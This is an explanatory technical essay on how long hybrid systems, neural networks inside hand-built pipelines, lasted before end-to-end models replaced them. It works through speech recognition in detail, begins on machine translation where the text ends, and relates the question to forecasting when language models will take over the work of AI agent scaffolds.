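# How long hybrid systems lasted before end-to-end learning replaced them, and what this implies for AI agents

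## Pipelines, hybrids and end-to-end systems, and how to date a takeover

A hybrid AI system is a program in which neural networks do some of the work inside a structure that people designed by hand. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Networks entered speech recognition, machine translation, computer vision, Go, chess and speech translation as parts of larger hand-built systems, and researchers in each field later tried to make a single network do the whole job. The length of this hybrid stage now matters in practice because AI agents are usually hybrids too. They combine a language model (a network trained to continue text) with a hand-built scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and control flow that let the model act. If earlier hybrids gave way to single models after some typical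 interval, that interval might help forecast when models will take over the scaffold's work. But its length depends heavily on what counts as a hybrid and which events we date.

### Where the network sits

A pipeline is a system of separately built parts, each of which does one step and passes its output to the next. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) divides the classical speech recogniser into four parts. The first extracts acoustic features from the sound. An acoustic model scores how well those features fit possible speech sounds, a language model scores how plausible a string of words is, and a search algorithm looks for the transcript with the best combined score.

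Building a system in parts makes it easier to explain and its pieces easier to reuse, but the drawbacks are similar across fields. In dialogue systems, according to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), errors grow as they pass from module to module, and engineers who change one module must adapt all the later ones. In driverless cars, later modules cannot recover information that an earlier module left out. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives the example of a detector that passes on boxes around objects but not its uncertainty about them. The detector also learns to find all objects equally well, wherever they are, although only some of them matter for driving.

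A hybrid keeps the hand-built structure and puts trained networks into it. (Speech researchers use "hybrid" more narrowly, for one particular way of combining a network with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as a walk through unseen states. The wider sense applies in all the cases below.) The network can sit in four places:

```
feature:    input → hand-built system that uses a NETWORK's score → output
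rescorer:   input → hand-built system → candidate outputs → NETWORK → output
evaluator:  input → hand-written search ⇄ NETWORK → output
core:       input → hand-built preparation → NETWORK → hand-built finishing → output
```

A network used as a neural feature supplies one of several scores or representations, and the older system determines how it is used. In neural rescoring, the older system produces a list of candidates and the network re-ranks them. Rescoring is easy to add to an existing system, but it can only improve results so far because the network can only pick from the candidates on the list.

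An evaluator works inside the loop. The standard example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its master algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of automatic program generation, describes AlphaGo's networks as subroutines of that search. A policy network suggests promising moves, and a value network judges positions. Whether such a search should count as a hand-built part at all is a question for the Go case.

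In the last arrangement, the network performs the main task, and the hand-designed steps around it are left over from earlier designs. People often call such systems end-to-end already, which makes the takeover hard to date.

### What "end-to-end" can mean

From here on, an end-to-end system means one model trained on a single objective to map the raw input to the final output. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) emphasizes the training procedure, which calculates how every weight in the system affected the final error and adjusts them all together. The advantage is that no part learns a separate goal that fits badly with the final one. But in Glasmachers's experiments on networks made of several non-trivial modules, joint training was sometimes very inefficient. In the worst case no module learned anything, although each could learn once the others were trained and frozen.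 Glasmachers admits that the test problems were somewhat contrived, but they still show that training everything at once isn't necessarily better, so whether it is better has to be judged by the results in each case.

In practice, "end-to-end" covers much more than joint training. Prabhavalkar and colleagues distinguish eight things speech researchers may mean by it. The right-hand column gives one way a speech recogniser presented as end-to-end can fail to satisfy each.

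| Meaning | What it requires | How a system can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | One computation, with no separate acoustic and language models | Designers add an outside language model because it improves accuracy |
| Single-pass search | All knowledge comes together before any decision | A second pass re-ranks the results of the first |
| Joint training | One objective sets all the weights | Designers freeze one part while they train the rest |
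| One kind of data | Only recordings with transcripts | Text without audio trains a language model |
| Training from scratch | No earlier model or alignment to start from | Training starts from a network that has already learned from unlabelled speech |
| No secondary knowledge sources | No pronunciation dictionary or list of speech sounds | A dictionary helps to choose the word pieces |
| Vocabulary | No separate procedure for choosing output units | An algorithm such as byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent letter sequences, picks them beforehand |
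| Generic design | The model learns the constraints of the task from data | The architecture forces the text to follow the order of the sound |

Few systems pass all eight tests. Google's first production recogniser of this type, on the Pixel 4 phone in 2019, had a neural core that turned sound into text as the user spoke. A second network then rescored its hypotheses, and a separate component favoured particular phrases, which in such systems are typically items such as contact names and song titles. Its core was far more integrated than the classical recogniser's, but the system failed the single-pass test.

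Some older systems also pass some of these tests, so the tests do not cleanly separate old from new. Many classical recognisers search in a single pass. Researchers have trained the networks inside hidden Markov systems from scratch, and have built such systems to work with letters instead of speech sounds. Prabhavalkar and colleagues settle on a demanding definition of end-to-end speech recognition. It requires an integrated model that allows joint training and recognition, both aimed at the lowest expected word error rate, without separately obtained knowledge. A system that uses an outside language model or a pronunciation dictionary does not fully meet that definition.

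Speech translation has a similar problem. The older method is a cascade of separately trained models, in which a recogniser writes a transcript and a translation model translates it. In *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, Sperber and Paulik (2020) distinguish how a system learns from how it produces its answer, since the label "end-to-end" can refer to either. Engineers can train both models in a cascade jointly and still have a system that commits to an intermediate result before it translates, so it is end-to-end only in training. They can also build a model that goes directly from sound to foreign text, but train it partly on recognition and translation data because recordings paired with translations are scarce. That training data may bring back some of the cascade's weaknesses. Sperber and Paulik conclude that the field has many intermediate designs rather than a simple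 choice between two.

A takeover counts here when the main part of the system meets the first and third rows of the table, meaning that one model, trained on one objective, does the work that several parts used to do. An outside language model, a second pass or a separately chosen vocabulary counts as a leftover part, and the ones that survived are listed with each case. A rule that allowed no leftover parts would be less useful, because hardly anything would qualify and most takeovers would not count as having happened. The threshold is a judgement about degree, and a stricter one would make some of the dates below later.

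### Five dates and the lag between them

"When did neural networks take over?" has at least five reasonable answers, one for each of these events:

- *Hybrid win date*: a hybrid first clearly beat the best system without neural parts.
- *End-to-end debut*: an end-to-end system first worked on the full task, whether or not it won.
- *Crossover date*: an end-to-end system first beat the best hybrid under comparable conditions.
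- *Deployment date*: a large public service first ran on the end-to-end system.
- *Hybrid exit date*: hybrids had largely gone from both competitions and products.

A lag is the time between any two of these dates. Unless otherwise stated, it runs from the hybrid win date to the crossover date.

The first date marks when a hybrid system first beats its rivals, which can be long after the first hybrid appears. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), places the first hybrid speech recognisers at around 1990. Those systems came close to their rivals without passing them, and were too slow to train on the computers of the time. Hybrids had pulled ahead by 2012. Counting from the first hybrid instead of the first winning one therefore adds about 22 years to the lag. The events can also happen in a different order from the list. Researchers published a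 training method for later end-to-end recognisers in 2006, well before hybrids had won, so a field can be working on the third stage when the second has barely started.

The crossover date is the hardest to establish because it requires "comparable conditions". The two systems should be given the same test and, as far as possible, learn from the same data. Even then, which system does better can depend on how much data there is. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that end-to-end recognisers do very well when training data is abundant but scale poorly to languages with little of it. Sperber and Paulik ask for comparisons at two or more amounts of data for much the same reason. End-to-end systems may therefore take the lead in English years before they do in a language with few recordings.

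An invented example shows how much the measured length of a hybrid period can depend on the dates chosen. Suppose postal services use software to read handwritten addresses, and the best hand-built reader misreads 12 in 100. In 2008 a hybrid misreads 9. In 2010 somebody trains a single network to read the full address from the photograph; it works, but misreads 20. By 2014 a single network misreads 4, while the best hybrid misreads 5 on the same test with the same training data. A national postal service switches to a single network in 2016, and by 2018 hybrids have almost disappeared from sorting offices and from the yearly competition.

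The end-to-end debut came two years after the hybrid win, the crossover six years after it, and the hybrid exit ten years after it. Each figure is historically accurate, but for a new kind of hybrid that first won in 2025, a forecaster could use them to date the takeover to 2027, 2031 or 2035. A forecaster who compared the two-year figure from one field with the ten-year figure from another would also find a large difference between the fields where there may be none.

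The dates are uncertain too. Suppose the 2008 margin could have been due to chance and the first convincing win came in 2009, while different test sets put the crossover anywhere from 2013 to 2015. The six-year lag could then be anywhere from four years (2009 to 2013) to seven (2008 to 2015).

For this reason, every case ends with its five dates and the evidence and uncertainty for each. If an event has not happened, its entry is "not yet", and the time elapsed so far is only a lower bound on any lag that ends with that event. Leaving such cases out would make hybrids look shorter-lived than they are, because the longest-lasting ones would be missing.

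### How the fields keep score

Whether one system "beat" another depends on the measure, and the six fields and the work on agents use five main ones.

Word error rate, the usual measure in speech recognition, counts the word changes needed to turn the system's transcript into the correct one, as a percentage of the length of the correct one:

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{substitutions} + \text{deletions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

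A lower word error rate is better. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a recogniser makes six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against a correct transcript of 13 words, which gives a rate of 76.9%. The rate can go above 100% because insertions count as errors.

BLEU, long the usual measure in machine translation, scores how many of the system's words and short word sequences also occur in a human translation. It takes the geometric mean of the precision for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and applies a penalty if the output is too short. A higher score is better. *Machine Translation*, a chapter of the same textbook, warns that overlap measures of this sort suit changes to a single system but do poorly at comparing different translation architectures. Dating a takeover requires comparing architectures, so a date that rests on BLEU alone deserves less trust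 than one that human raters confirm.

Mean average precision is the measure for object detection, where a system draws boxes around the things in a picture. For each class of object, average precision summarises the trade-off between precision (the share of the system's detections that are right) and recall (the share of the real objects that it finds), and the final score is the mean over all classes (*A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches*, 2023). A detection counts as right if its box overlaps the true box by enough. The traditional score uses a single overlap threshold of 0.5, while the newer COCO benchmark averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 (*Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection*, 2018). A given score is harder to reach on the COCO measure, so old and new scores can't be compared directly.

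Elo, the rating system for chess and Go, rates players from their results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A player rated $d$ points higher can expect a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the available points, or about 76% for a lead of 200 and 91% for a lead of 400. Ratings are relative to the pool of opponents and the playing conditions, including thinking time and hardware.

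Task success rate, the common measure for agents, is the share of assigned tasks an agent completes, as judged by an automatic check or a person. The score depends on both the model and its scaffold, so measuring one's contribution requires comparing scores with the other held fixed.

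## Speech recognition: neural networks inside hidden Markov models

In speech recognition, hybrids took from about 1990 to 2011 to clearly beat the best systems without a neural network. End-to-end systems then overtook the hybrids on most tests in less than ten years. Following a recording through the classical recogniser shows what hybrids and end-to-end systems each replaced.

### How the classical recogniser works

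The recogniser starts by cutting the sound into short slices, typically one every 10 milliseconds. It turns each slice into a list of numbers that mostly describe its energy at different pitches. If $x_t$ is the slice at time $t$ and $X$ is the whole recording, the recogniser looks for the word sequence $W$ that maximises

$$p(X \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The language model supplies $P(W)$, the probability of the words themselves, and can learn it from text alone. Calculating the other factor, how well the recording fits the words, requires a pronunciation lexicon and an acoustic model. The lexicon lists each word as a sequence of speech sounds. The acoustic model, a hidden Markov model (HMM), represents each sound by one or more states, and the states of successive sounds form a chain that represents the word. With each slice of the recording, the HMM either stays in its current state or moves to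 the next, so a slowly spoken vowel keeps it in the vowel's state for longer.

Each state $q$ has an emission probability $p(x_t \mid q)$, the likelihood that the state produces the slice $x_t$. As late as 2012, most recognisers calculated it with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves fitted to examples of that state.

The search combines all these scores. *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, a 1990s overview by Bourlard and Morgan, describes the usual method. The program goes through the recording slice by slice and keeps only the best path to each state. At the end, it traces the best overall path backwards and reads off the words.

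### Replacing the Gaussian mixtures

The early hybrids changed only the source of the emission scores:

1. The network receives a slice, usually with a few of its neighbours, and outputs a probability $P(q \mid x_t)$ for every HMM state.
2. The system divides each probability by the state's prior $P(q)$, which is the share of the training slices that belong to that state.
3. The HMM uses the result in place of the Gaussian mixture's score, and the search runs as before.

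The second step is there because the network estimates the probability of a state given the sound, while the HMM needs the probability of the sound given a state. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$\frac{P(q \mid x_t)}{P(q)} = \frac{p(x_t \mid q)}{p(x_t)}$$

The right-hand side is the emission probability divided by $p(x_t)$, which speech researchers call a scaled likelihood. Because $p(x_t)$ is the same for every state, dividing by it can't change which path scores highest.

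Suppose the network gives one state a probability of 0.30 and another 0.20, and that the first makes up 15% of the training slices and the second only 2%. Dividing each probability by the state's frequency gives scaled likelihoods of 2 and 10. The first state is more probable, but only because it is common; the sound is much better evidence for the second. *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling part 1*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, describes the division as factoring out the frequencies in the acoustic training data so that the HMM can bring in better estimates. Without the division, the system would count the frequency of a sound twice.

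Dividing the network's probabilities by the priors made a large difference in one of the earliest hybrids. At the end of the 1980s Bourlard and Morgan, in *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM*, trained small networks on German sentences from a single speaker and tested them with a vocabulary of 918 words. With one slice as input, the division raised accuracy (100% minus the word error rate) from 27.3% to 49.7%. With nine slices, it raised accuracy from 40.9% to 51.9%.

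However, the same HMM with simple frequency counts instead of a network reached 52.6%, so the network had not yet improved on them. It did better only after Bourlard and Morgan improved the labels that matched slices to sounds, when it reached 65.3% and the counts reached 56.9%. On three speakers, with a cruder starting point for those labels, the network's lead was 5.3, 4.5 and 0.1 percentage points. The best network in these experiments had no hidden layer, and it was compared with a deliberately simple recogniser rather than the strongest of the day.

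Later hybrids did better against strong competitors. Bourlard and Morgan report that ABBOT, a hybrid from Cambridge University, performed slightly better than any other leading European system in a European evaluation in the 1990s and needed about a tenth of the computing. One could therefore date the first hybrid win to the 1990s, although the margin was small and the field didn't switch to hybrids.

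*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) gives two reasons why neural networks did not replace Gaussian mixtures earlier. Networks with one hidden layer did not improve on the mixtures by enough, and the computers and training methods of the time could not handle many layers and a lot of data. In practice, networks were mainly used in those years to supply extra inputs, called neural features, to Gaussian systems.

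### The hybrid's return in 2011

The decisive result came from Microsoft, where Seide, Li and Yu (2011) tested a hybrid on recorded telephone conversations in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. The hybrid had a word error rate of 18.5%, about a third lower than the 27.4% of a well-trained Gaussian system. It kept the 1990 structure of a network inside an HMM, but the network now had many layers and its outputs stood for much finer units. Each unit was a speech sound in the context of its two neighbours, with similar contexts grouped together, and such a system can have thousands of these units.

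Hinton and colleagues wrote for four groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, that had all succeeded in similar ways with deep networks. They report that these networks did well against highly tuned Gaussian systems on five large-vocabulary tasks, and beat the best existing results by a wide margin on some of them. Their explanation is that Gaussian mixtures are poor at exploiting the structure of speech, which is much simpler than it appears from the raw numbers because a few movements of the mouth and throat produce it. For example, a suitable model needs only a few parameters to describe points close to the surface of a sphere, but a Gaussian mixture needs a very large number of bell curves.

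Training the new networks still depended on the old method. A Gaussian recogniser aligned the recordings with their transcripts to label each slice with its state, and the networks were trained on those labels. The lexicon, the language model and the search also stayed the same.

Hybrids kept improving for years after that, partly because neural networks replaced more of their components. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) describes a Microsoft system that combined several neural acoustic models with several neural language models. On the Switchboard test, in which strangers discuss a set topic by telephone, its word error rate was 5.8%, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. On CallHome, where friends and relatives talk freely, it was 11.0%, against 11.3%. End-to-end recognisers had existed for a year or two by then, but they were much less accurate.

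### Three ways to remove the hand-built parts

Most end-to-end recognisers of the following years belong to three families. Each can output letters or word pieces (frequent letter sequences) directly, so it doesn't need a lexicon. The families differ in how they match sound to text and in what else they can omit.

The oldest is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the training method from 2006. It removes the need for an earlier recogniser to label the slices. For every slice the network outputs either a letter or a "blank". To get the text, the system merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. In an example from Prabhavalkar and colleagues, ten slices with the outputs "s – – e e – e e – –" become "see", and the blank in the middle keeps the two e's apart. Many other sequences also give "see", and training adds up the probabilities of all of them:

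$$P(C \mid X) = \sum_{A} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $C$ is the text, $A$ is any sequence of outputs $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that reduces to it, and $h_t$ is the network's internal description of slice $t$. No one has to specify which slice goes with which letter. The formula's weakness is that its product treats each output as independent of the others once the sound is known, so it cannot represent the tendency of some letters and words to follow others.

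Attention models restore that knowledge. An encoder network turns the recording into a sequence of internal descriptions. A decoder network then writes the text one unit at a time, basing each unit on the text so far and a new weighted average of those descriptions. Because each unit depends on the earlier ones, the decoder also works as a language model, and a separate one is no longer strictly necessary. But the weights can fall anywhere in the recording, so the basic design has to wait until the speaker has finished. This freedom is useful in translation, where word order changes, but mostly unnecessary in speech recognition. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Li, 2021) notes that most developers therefore train attention models together with a CTC objective, which keeps the text in step with the sound.

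The recurrent neural network transducer, or "transducer", combines advantages of both. A prediction network processes the text so far, and a joint network combines its output with the description of the current slice. The model then outputs either another unit of text or a blank, which moves it on to the next slice. Each output depends on the previous text, so the transducer avoids CTC's independence assumption. It uses only sound that has already arrived, so it can transcribe while the person is still talking.

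### The contests from 2015 to 2023

*Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) presented an attention model that wrote whole transcripts letter by letter. Without a dictionary or language model, it had a word error rate of 14.1% on part of Google's voice search test, compared with 8.0% for Google's best HMM hybrid.

Two years later, Google's researchers reversed the result. In *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017) trained an improved version of the same design on 15 million voice search recordings, about 12,500 hours. Replacing letters with word pieces lowered the error rate from 9.2% to 9.0%, and using several attention patterns in parallel lowered it to 8.0%. Four changes to the training procedure lowered it to 5.8%, and the largest gain among them came from training the model directly to minimise the expected number of word errors.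 Re-ranking the candidate transcripts with a large outside language model lowered the rate to 5.6%.

Google's production hybrid had a word error rate of 6.7% on the same test. On dictation, which the new model was not specifically trained for, its error rate was 4.1%, compared with 5.0% for the hybrid. Both systems used a second pass, but the new model had a lower error rate on voice search even without one.

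This is the earliest good candidate for the crossover, but it has limitations. The recordings came from Google's own traffic, so outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison, and the model was trained on far more transcribed speech than most laboratories have. Unlike the production system, the model also needed the complete recording before it could transcribe anything.

Hybrids stayed ahead for longer on public data. The usual test is LibriSpeech, a collection of about 960 hours of read English with a "clean" test set and a harder one called "other". *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (Lüscher, Beck and colleagues, May 2019) compared a hybrid and an attention model built at the same university, with the same software and on the same recordings. The hybrid had word error rates of 2.7% on clean and 5.7% on other, against 3.3% and 10.3% for the attention model. The gap was much larger with only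 100 hours of training speech.

A few weeks earlier, however, Park, Chan and colleagues (2019) at Google had published a much better attention model in *SpecAugment*. During training, they treated each recording's spectrogram (a picture of its energy over time and pitch) as an image and blanked out random bands of pitches and stretches of time, which changed each time they reused the recording. Before this change, their networks had fitted the training recordings too closely. Afterwards, the networks didn't fit them closely enough, a problem that Park and colleagues could reduce with larger networks and longer training, which took about 24 days for the largest model.

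| System on LibriSpeech | Speech for training | Outside language model | Clean, % | Other, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, baseline | 100 hours | Word counts | 5.8 | 18.6 |
| Attention, baseline | 100 hours | None | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Hybrid, baseline | 960 hours | Word counts | 4.8 | 10.7 |
| Attention, baseline | 960 hours | None | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid, best | 960 hours | Neural | 2.7 | 5.7 |
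| Attention, best | 960 hours | Neural | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Attention with SpecAugment | 960 hours | None | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Attention with SpecAugment | 960 hours | Neural | 2.5 | 5.8 |

*Word error rates. The first six rows are from Lüscher and colleagues, the last two from Park and colleagues.*

The baseline rows show how much the result depended on the amount of data. With about ten times as much speech, the attention model's disadvantage disappeared on the clean set, although it remained large on the other set. But the systems differed in more than architecture. The hybrid had a language model trained on a large body of text, and the attention model had none. Lüscher and colleagues also had to train the attention model for longer, with about 27 passes through the data compared with 2.5 for the hybrid's acoustic network.

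The hybrid did better, but it took a great deal of preparation. Lüscher and colleagues first trained a Gaussian recogniser in several stages, including one that adjusted it to individual speakers, and used it to label the slices for the network. They tried 9,000, 12,000 and 20,000 sound states, and 12,000 worked clearly best. Replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a network then cut the error rate from 8.4% to 4.8% on clean and from 23.1% to 10.7% on other. Neural language models accounted for much of the remaining improvement.

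The best systems from the two groups were practically tied on LibriSpeech in the spring of 2019. Park and colleagues did better by 0.2 percentage points on the "clean" test set, and Lüscher and colleagues did better by 0.1 points on the "other" test set. The comparison slightly favours the end-to-end side, because only that side used data augmentation, and Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that SpecAugment improves hybrids too.

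Park and colleagues beat the hybrids more clearly on Switchboard, using the standard 300-hour training set. Their model had a word error rate of 6.8% on the Switchboard part of the test and 14.1% on CallHome, compared with 8.3% and 17.3% for the best previous hybrid trained on that set. Microsoft's 5.8% from 2016 came from a combination of many models and isn't part of this 300-hour comparison. Even without an outside language model, the new system did better than the hybrid, with 7.2% and 14.6%. The hybrid was from 2018, so it also didn't use SpecAugment.

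*A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model...* (Sainath, He et al., 2020) compared an end-to-end recogniser small enough for a phone with the hybrid on Google's servers. This comparison added the demands of a real product, since both systems had to transcribe while the user spoke and detect when the user had finished. The end-to-end system had a lower word error rate on voice search, 6.1% against 6.6%. It was also more than 400 times smaller, at 0.18 gigabytes against about 87, most of which was the hybrid's second-pass language model.

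The phone system was only slightly faster. In the slowest tenth of cases, it took at least 780 milliseconds to close the microphone after the user stopped speaking, compared with 870 milliseconds for the server system. But the phone's second pass took longer to compute, which offset most of that difference. Sainath and colleagues therefore present the main result as an 8% lower error rate at the same total delay.

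The win also depended on the second pass, in which an attention model rescored the candidates produced by a transducer. On its own, the transducer had an error rate of 6.8%, slightly worse than the hybrid. Before the researchers added end-of-speech detection, it had reached 6.2% against the hybrid's 6.3%. Adding a separate detector, which sometimes cut users off, raised the transducer's error rate to 7.4%, and training the transducer itself to predict the end of the query brought it back down to 6.8%. For that training, the researchers used a conventional recogniser to find when each speaker had really stopped. The HMM was therefore still used to train the system that replaced it in the product, much as Gaussian systems had been used to train the hybrids of 2012.

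By 2023, end-to-end systems had clearly overtaken hybrids on the benchmarks. Prabhavalkar and colleagues put the error rates of the best published hybrids at about 2.3% and 4.9% on LibriSpeech's two test sets, and those of the best end-to-end systems at 1.8% and 3.7%. On Switchboard, with 300 hours of training speech, the best hybrid had an error rate of 6.6% and the best end-to-end system 5.4%. That hybrid beat Park and colleagues' 2019 end-to-end result, so hybrids were still improving after they lost the lead. End-to-end systems improved faster, through new network architectures trained with SpecAugment and later, on LibriSpeech, through training on large amounts of untranscribed speech.

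### Why products changed more slowly

In 2021 Li, who works at Microsoft, wrote that end-to-end models had the best accuracy on most benchmarks, but a large proportion of commercial systems were still hybrids. Companies had to consider more than accuracy, and engineers had spent decades optimising hybrids for their other requirements.

Most commercial recognisers have to transcribe speech while the user is still talking, which ruled out the basic attention model, even though it had produced the early successes. Researchers developed versions that attend to one chunk of sound at a time, but these need complicated rules for choosing the chunks, and Li reports that industry mostly preferred transducers. Transducers tend to delay outputting a word until later sound has made it more certain, so developers had to add penalties or restrictions in training to reduce the delay.

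A second difficulty was that an end-to-end model learns from recordings with transcripts, whereas a hybrid's language model can learn from any text. At Google the difference was very large. Sainath and colleagues mention a trillion words of text for the conventional language model. A hybrid also keeps its language model separate from its acoustic model, unlike an end-to-end system, so a company that wants its recogniser to handle medical dictation can replace only the language model.

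Adding an outside language model to an end-to-end system is possible but creates a complication. The system has already learned from its transcripts which words are common, so the addition counts word frequency twice. One remedy is to estimate this internal language model and subtract its score:

$$\log P(C \mid X) - \alpha \log P_{\text{internal}}(C) + \beta \log P_{\text{outside}}(C)$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much each language model affects the score. Subtracting the logarithm of a probability is equivalent to dividing by that probability. Bourlard and Morgan also divided by a prior, but for single states rather than whole texts. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that the corrected score resembles that of a classical hybrid. Separating sound from language had practical value, and engineers who had removed that separation found a way to restore part of it.

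Rare words were difficult for a related reason. The model has few examples to learn from when a name rarely occurs in transcribed speech, even though that name may be the most important word in a request to call someone. The Pixel 4 component that favoured particular phrases, a hand-built finite-state network (a graph of permitted word sequences), was meant for such cases. Prabhavalkar and colleagues call it critical for accurate results on diverse queries.

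Data could replace the pronunciation lexicon more fully. The hybrid system in Sainath and colleagues' study handled accents through a lexicon with several pronunciations per word. Their transducer had no lexicon, and at first it did worse than the hybrid on four of six accents. After they added recordings from eight more English-speaking countries, it did better than the hybrid on four, tied on Kenyan English and did slightly worse on South African English. The largest improvement was on Indian English, where the transducer's error rate fell from 24.7% to 17.8%, compared with 23.9% for the hybrid.

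Google put an end-to-end recogniser on phones, where the server hybrid was least suitable, before it had shown that such a system could beat the hybrid on both accuracy and delay. The reason was probably size, since the 87-gigabyte hybrid was too large for a phone. Recognition on the device also works without a connection and keeps the recording private.

Google then improved it with each generation. The 2020 version, for the Pixel 5, wrote words sooner and closed the microphone faster. The 2021 version, for the Pixel 6, used a newer encoder and, according to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, was significantly better than the 80-gigabyte model in the cloud. It still had two passes, and it had gained a neural language model that rescored the output to help with rare names. In the same survey, Prabhavalkar and colleagues observed in 2023 that end-to-end models were still less dominant in commercial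 systems than in research.

### The five dates

| Event | Date | Evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid win | 2011 | Seide and colleagues cut the error rate on telephone speech by a third | The 1990s if ABBOT's slight lead counts; 2012 if several laboratories must agree |
| End-to-end debut | 2015 | *Listen, Attend and Spell* transcribes voice searches but loses to the hybrid | 2014 if an earlier CTC system that wrote letters counts |
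| Crossover | 2019 | Park and colleagues win on Switchboard | 2017 on Google's private data; 2020 if the system must also write as the user speaks |
| Deployment | 2019 | Google's Pixel 4 phone | Rescoring and phrase biasing remained as leftover parts |
| Hybrid exit | Not before 2023 | Hybrids were common in products in 2021 and had not disappeared by 2023 | The exit from research came earlier than the exit from products |

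The lag from the hybrid win in 2011 to the crossover in 2019 is eight years. It could be as short as five years (2012 to 2017) or as long as nine (2011 to 2020), depending on how the two events are dated. If ABBOT's slight lead in the 1990s counts as the win, the lag is at least 20 years. Deployment also came eight years after the 2011 win, and the hybrid exit came at least twelve years after it.

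The lag to crossover is about 29 years if counted from the first hybrids of around 1990, but that includes some 21 years in which hybrids had not clearly won. The eight years from 2011 measure how long a hand-built structure lasted once the networks inside it were good. That is closer to the position of today's AI agents, whose language models are already strong, so the eight-year figure is more relevant for comparison with other fields.

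## Machine translation: neural scores inside phrase-based systems

In machine translation, end-to-end systems overtook hybrids about two years after a hybrid first won by a wide margin, compared with eight years in speech recognition. The gap is about nine years if counted from 2007, when neural components first clearly helped. Hybrids were easy to build because the older systems chose between translations by adding up weighted scores, and a neural network could supply another score.

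### How a phrase-based system chooses a translation

A phrase-based system learns from parallel text, sentences paired with human translations. An alignment program first estimates which words in each pair correspond. The system then builds a phrase table, which lists short word sequences with their possible translations and a score for each translation. A "phrase" can be any run of words, including a single one.

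A program called the decoder uses this table to translate new sentences. *Improving Neural Machine Translation through Phrase-based Forced Decoding* (Zhang, Utiyama and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure. The decoder starts with an empty translation, picks a phrase from the source sentence and adds one of that phrase's translations. It repeats this until it has covered every source word. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the decoder groups partial translations by how many source words they cover and keeps only the best few in each group.

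The best translation is the one with the highest log-linear score. Koehn (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation*, writes it as a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_j \lambda_j\, h_j(x)$$

Here $x$ is a candidate translation, each $h_j$ is a feature function that gives it a number, and $\lambda_j$ is that feature's weight. Many of the numbers are logarithms of probabilities. *Neural Machine Translation Leveraging Phrase-based Models in a Hybrid Search* (Dahlmann, Matusov and colleagues, 2017) lists standard features that include translation probabilities in both directions, a language model, a score for changes in word order, and counts of the words and phrases used. Engineers tune the weights, adjusting them until better translations of some held-out sentences get higher scores.

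In an invented example, a phrase-based system has to translate *Sie saß im Park auf einer Bank* ("She sat on a bench in the park"), where *Bank* can mean a bank or a bench. The phrase table scores "bank" higher because the training text included a lot of financial news. The language model scores "bench" slightly higher. A neural feature that takes the surrounding German words as input, including *Park*, scores "bench" much higher.

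| Feature | Weight | "…on a bank" | "…on a bench" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase table (log probability) | 1.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Language model (log probability) | 0.5 | −9.0 | −8.6 |
| **Score without the network** | | **−6.5** | **−7.3** |
| Neural feature (log probability) | 0.8 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| **Score with the network** | | **−9.7** | **−8.9** |

Adding the network's score turns a 0.8 lead for "bank" into a 0.8 lead for "bench". The network scores "bench" 2.0 higher than "bank" before weighting, so "bank" would still have won with any weight below 0.4. The network also can't introduce a word that the phrase table doesn't contain.

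The formula uses the same weights for every sentence, which Koehn identifies as a limitation. If the language model mattered less in short sentences, for instance, a weighted sum like this could not give it less weight there.

### From language models to a joint model

In 1997, two groups proposed neural translation networks much like today's, but the computers of the time could only train them on toy examples. Koehn traces the return of neural networks in translation to Holger Schwenk's 2007 work, which added neural language models to statistical systems and brought large improvements in public competitions. A neural language model can share what it learns between similar words, so it better handles word sequences that were not in its training data. Other groups were slow to adopt the idea, mainly because it needed so much computation.

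A language model scores only the output, so its score doesn't measure whether a fluent sentence means the same as the original. Researchers therefore also trained networks to score phrases paired with their translations. In 2014 Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues used one network to encode a phrase and another to estimate the probability of its translation, then added that estimate to a phrase-based system as a feature. On an English–French test, the BLEU score rose from 33.3 to 34.5.

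The largest gain came from Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*. Their network predicts each word of the translation from the three words before it and from a window of 11 source words:

$$P(T \mid S) \approx \prod_i P(t_i \mid t_{i-1}, t_{i-2}, t_{i-3}, S_i)$$

$T$ is the translation, $S$ is the source sentence and $t_i$ is the $i$-th word of the translation. The window $S_i$ is centred on the source word that corresponds to $t_i$. The network therefore acts as both a language model and a translation model, but it still relies on the old statistical system's alignment to place the window.

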